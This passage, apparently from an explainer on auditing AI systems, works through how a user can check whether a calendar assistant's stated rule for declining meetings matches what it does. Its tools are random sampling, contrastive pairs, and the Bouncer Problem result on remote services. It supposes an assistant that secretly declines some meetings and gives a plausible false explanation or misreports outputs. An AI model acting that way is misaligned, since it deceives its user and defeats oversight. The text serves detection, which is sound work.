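Few people would look through 299 invitations, but a program could. If the rule is precise, the program can apply it to each invitation and compare the result with what the assistant does, without anyone having to judge whether the decision is a good one. The program can't test a rule that uses "late" until somebody defines the word, for example as "after 5 pm".

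The invitations should also resemble the ones the assistant will receive. Three hundred invitations from a quiet summer might not reveal a problem that occurs only in the weeks before a deadline. A difference that affects one meeting in a thousand may still matter if that meeting is with the user's biggest client.

A verbal description can make the search much quicker. Suppose the assistant claims to decline only meetings that are both late and large, but secretly declines a quarter of small evening meetings, which make up 4% of the user's invitations. These declined meetings are 1% of all invitations, so a user checking at random needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. A user who has read the claim can test it on small evening meetings, where 11 checks give the same chance.

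The description directs attention only to what it mentions. If the assistant also declines everything from one recruiter, who writes about morning meetings, checking small evening meetings will never reveal that. A description can even draw attention away from a problem it leaves out. Similarly, when people guided a robot arm in Merker and colleagues' study, naming one feature made them less careful about another. Some checks therefore have to stay random.

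### Checking a service from outside

Random checks are harder when the system belongs to someone else. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it's because of their shoes. A customer can't prove the bouncer is lying from their own rejection alone, but could if they saw someone else get in wearing the same shoes.

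They prove that a customer can never detect such a lie from a single explanation by a remote service. For any yes-or-no decision, exactly half of the possible rules that ignore the forbidden features would have given the same answer. The service can therefore always pick a rule from that half and explain it instead of the rule it used. The explanation will be true of the customer and consistent with the decision.

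To expose the lie, a user needs two cases that differ only in the features the assistant claims to ignore. Suppose the assistant acts on H3 but says it declined a meeting because of the hour. The user can submit two 8 pm invitations that are identical except for the sending department. If the assistant accepted one and declined the other, that would show that the hour wasn't the reason.

Finding a suitable pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German loan records and assumed the lender wanted to conceal four kinds of information, including age and employment. Replacing all four in real profiles with another applicant's details changed the decision 4.25% of the time. By their calculation, someone would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident that a lender wasn't using this information. The formula above gives a less cautious figure of 107.

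Changing one kind at a time took between 301 and 2,555 pairs. A service could also block anyone who sends so many similar requests. Customers could pool their results, but each would have to reveal personal information to the others.

### Who picks the cases and who runs them

A false example is the easiest kind of deception to catch if someone independent can run the system. That protection is lost if the assistant only reports what it would do. Choosing the cases and computing the outputs are separate steps that can fail in different ways.

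| Who picks the cases | Where the outputs come from | What can still mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The assistant's own report | Lies and omissions |
| The assistant | An independent run | Omissions |
| The user | The assistant's own report | Lies |
| The user | An independent run | Failing to think of the case that matters |
| A random draw from real invitations | An independent run | Missing a rare problem |

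The outputs should always come from running the version that will manage the calendar, on a computer or account that the assistant doesn't control. The assistant has no legitimate need to report the outputs itself, and getting them this way prevents it from misreporting them.

The assistant should help choose the cases, because it may be the only one that knows which hypotheses it is considering. If it is honest but uncertain, its contrastive examples are the quickest way to resolve that uncertainty. But the user can't tell from those examples alone whether the assistant is honest, so other cases should come from the user, who may know about agendas, and from a random draw that neither of them can influence.

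A verbal description is still useful here if the assistant has to commit to a precise rule before anyone draws the cases. A program can then apply that rule to 299 random invitations, run the assistant on the same ones and show the user any where the results differ. If the assistant claims to follow H4 but acts on H1, a mismatch will appear at the first small evening meeting in the draw. If it admits to following H1, every result will match, and the user will have to decide whether H1 is what they want.
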